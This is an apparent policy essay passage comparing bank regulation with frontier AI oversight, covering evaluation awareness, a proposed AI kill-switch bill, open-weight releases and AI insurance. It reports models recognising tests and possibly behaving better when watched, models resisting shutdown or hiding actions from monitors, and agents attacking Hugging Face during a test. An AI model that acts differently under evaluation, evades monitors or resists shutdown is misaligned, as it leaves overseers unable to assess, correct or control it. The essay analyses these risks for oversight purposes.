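An AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a bank's loans don't change their behavior during a Federal Reserve stress test. Tests from 2025 gave reason for concern. In one set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being under evaluation in up to a third of runs. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being evaluated more often as its training went on, with the share rising from 20% to 80%.

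Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) summarise that evidence in *EvalDetectBench* and add a larger comparison. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. At each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest model did best.

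The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they think about being tested unprompted or behave differently as a result. But Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic calls models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

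This is a serious problem for the alignment robustness score. A model that detected every test could behave perfectly in all of them and score 1.0, however it behaved afterwards. The score can also be too low, since a model may behave badly if it classifies a test as a simulation with no real consequences.

Tests are still useful. If a model behaves dangerously in one, supervisors have a good reason to restrict it until somebody has explained the behaviour, but good behaviour is only a weak reason to relax the controls. Supervisors could use the method in *EvalDetectBench* to find the tests that models most easily recognise as tests, and then replace them. They could also compare test results with records of real use.

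Stress tests may also be too slow for frontier AI. The 2009 stress test took more than two months, which was acceptable because the banks' loans changed slowly. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that AI could help build new models too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

### Shutting down a model

Resolution has a closer parallel in AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to companies that offer a powerful model through an online service, if training the model took computing power worth more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off particular users and shut the model down completely.

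The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to act if the model resisted a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors or pursued an unintended goal. The department could also issue an order if unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own, so the company would carry out the order. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records for investigators, and could pay up to $20 million a day for disobeying. It could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime.

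A bank's living will also has to keep essential services running. The bill addresses the same need for AI by requiring officials to consider gradual steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its customers to an earlier version. A sudden shutdown could badly harm a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages. A good plan would therefore list such customers and include a test of whether the earlier version could do the work.

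The bill excludes incidents that occur inside structured testing, which is a large gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover such a case. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its role, which may explain why it fits the attack poorly. The bill was still in committee in late November.

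It also has no rules for a developer that runs out of money. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic has about $518 billion in future commitments for computing and infrastructure and made an operating loss of around $8 billion in 2025. If a developer in that position went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its most valuable assets, including its model weights. A resolution plan should settle who would guard the weights during a bankruptcy and who could buy them.

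### Released weights and the missing central bank

A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them and run the model on suitable computers without contacting the developer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The developer can remove the original file and publish a safer version, but it can't make people delete the old one. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

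Authorities could still order a cloud company to stop hosting a dangerous open-weight model, which would make the model harder to use at scale. But they have no way to find every private copy, and many copies would be in other countries, so their last chance to prevent the model from spreading is before its release.

When a bank's plans fail, a central bank can lend it money or support the whole market, and a credible promise to lend can be enough to end a run. But a promise cannot stop self-copying software or a spreading disease. Emergency teams can repair computers or distribute vaccines, but each kind of disaster needs a different response, and there may be no response to some of them. Mehta concludes that prevention matters more for AI because it has no equivalent of a central bank.

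### Insurance as a substitute for capital

Compulsory insurance is probably the nearest substitute for capital buffers, because it provides money to pay victims when a developer can't. It could also improve safety, since an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices.

Nuclear power is the main precedent. In 1957 American insurers would cover only about $60 million for an accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million more from the government. Plant owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and contributions from all reactor owners bring the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to about that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for any damage above it.

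The nuclear insurance scheme has enough money for an accident like Three Mile Island, which cost insurers about $71 million. It would not have had enough for Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimates cost more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. The scheme gives victims a source of compensation, but taxpayers or victims would probably bear most of the cost of the worst accidents.

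Insurers offer far less cover for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. The biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one specialist insurer said "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

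Some insurers are reducing the cover they already provide. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Standard wording now lets insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general business policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects that exclusions will cause more disputes and says it will advise clients to avoid insurers that impose them. It has a commercial interest in clients being able to buy cover.

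Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI, and each has a 1% chance every year of causing a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million in total. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault affects them together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims from one AI provider's error.

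A pool like the nuclear industry's would provide more money. If six developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion after an accident at any one of them, victims could receive as much as $120 billion, but that is only 6% of the losses from a $2 trillion disaster. The developers might also be unable to pay when victims needed the money, because a terrible AI accident would frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry. Banks that bought protection from AIG had a similar problem in 2008.

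Insurance also gives weaker incentives to prevent very large accidents than smaller ones. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $2 trillion, so it will concentrate on common, fairly small errors. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. That would make private insurance easier to sell, but developers would have less reason to be careful unless the government charged them according to their risk.

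Insurers can also discourage internal reporting of safety problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord that developers signed in September. He noted that an insurer might refuse to protect executives from lawsuits over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. The threat of losing that protection could make executives fix the problem, but it could also make them prefer that nobody reported it.

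Compulsory insurance is still worth having for accidents on the scale of a large cyberattack, where the victims are identifiable and money can repair most of the damage. The tests that insurers run before selling a policy would give regulators another source of information. For larger disasters, regulators would have to rely on controls over the models themselves.

### What carries over

Incident reporting carries over best because it doesn't require anyone to calculate how dangerous a model is. Reports of near misses could also gradually build a record like the one banks have for defaults. The rules should cover tests and internal use, where this summer's break-ins began. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline looks too long, since the attack on Hugging Face took about three days. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is better. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon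 Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The practice of tracking shared weaknesses also transfers from finance to AI, though financial regulators needed decades to build good records of how banks are connected. An AI clearinghouse could start by asking which cloud companies, open-source tools and test suites each developer uses. If every developer relied on the same test suite, a flaw in it could leave the same dangerous behaviour undetected in all their models. The clearinghouse would have to guard its records, because a list of attacks that work on several models would be extremely useful to criminals.

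Triggers agreed in advance are the most useful part of Mehta's proposal, provided they depend on observable events. For example, a test could stop automatically when an agent contacts a computer outside its permitted network, and restart once a named person has reviewed the logs. A short pause, like a trading halt, does little harm and is easy to reverse. The trigger must stop the system, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not do. A developer could avoid a trigger based on test results by not running the test, so a minimum number of independent testing hours would help, even though those hours can't substitute for capital.
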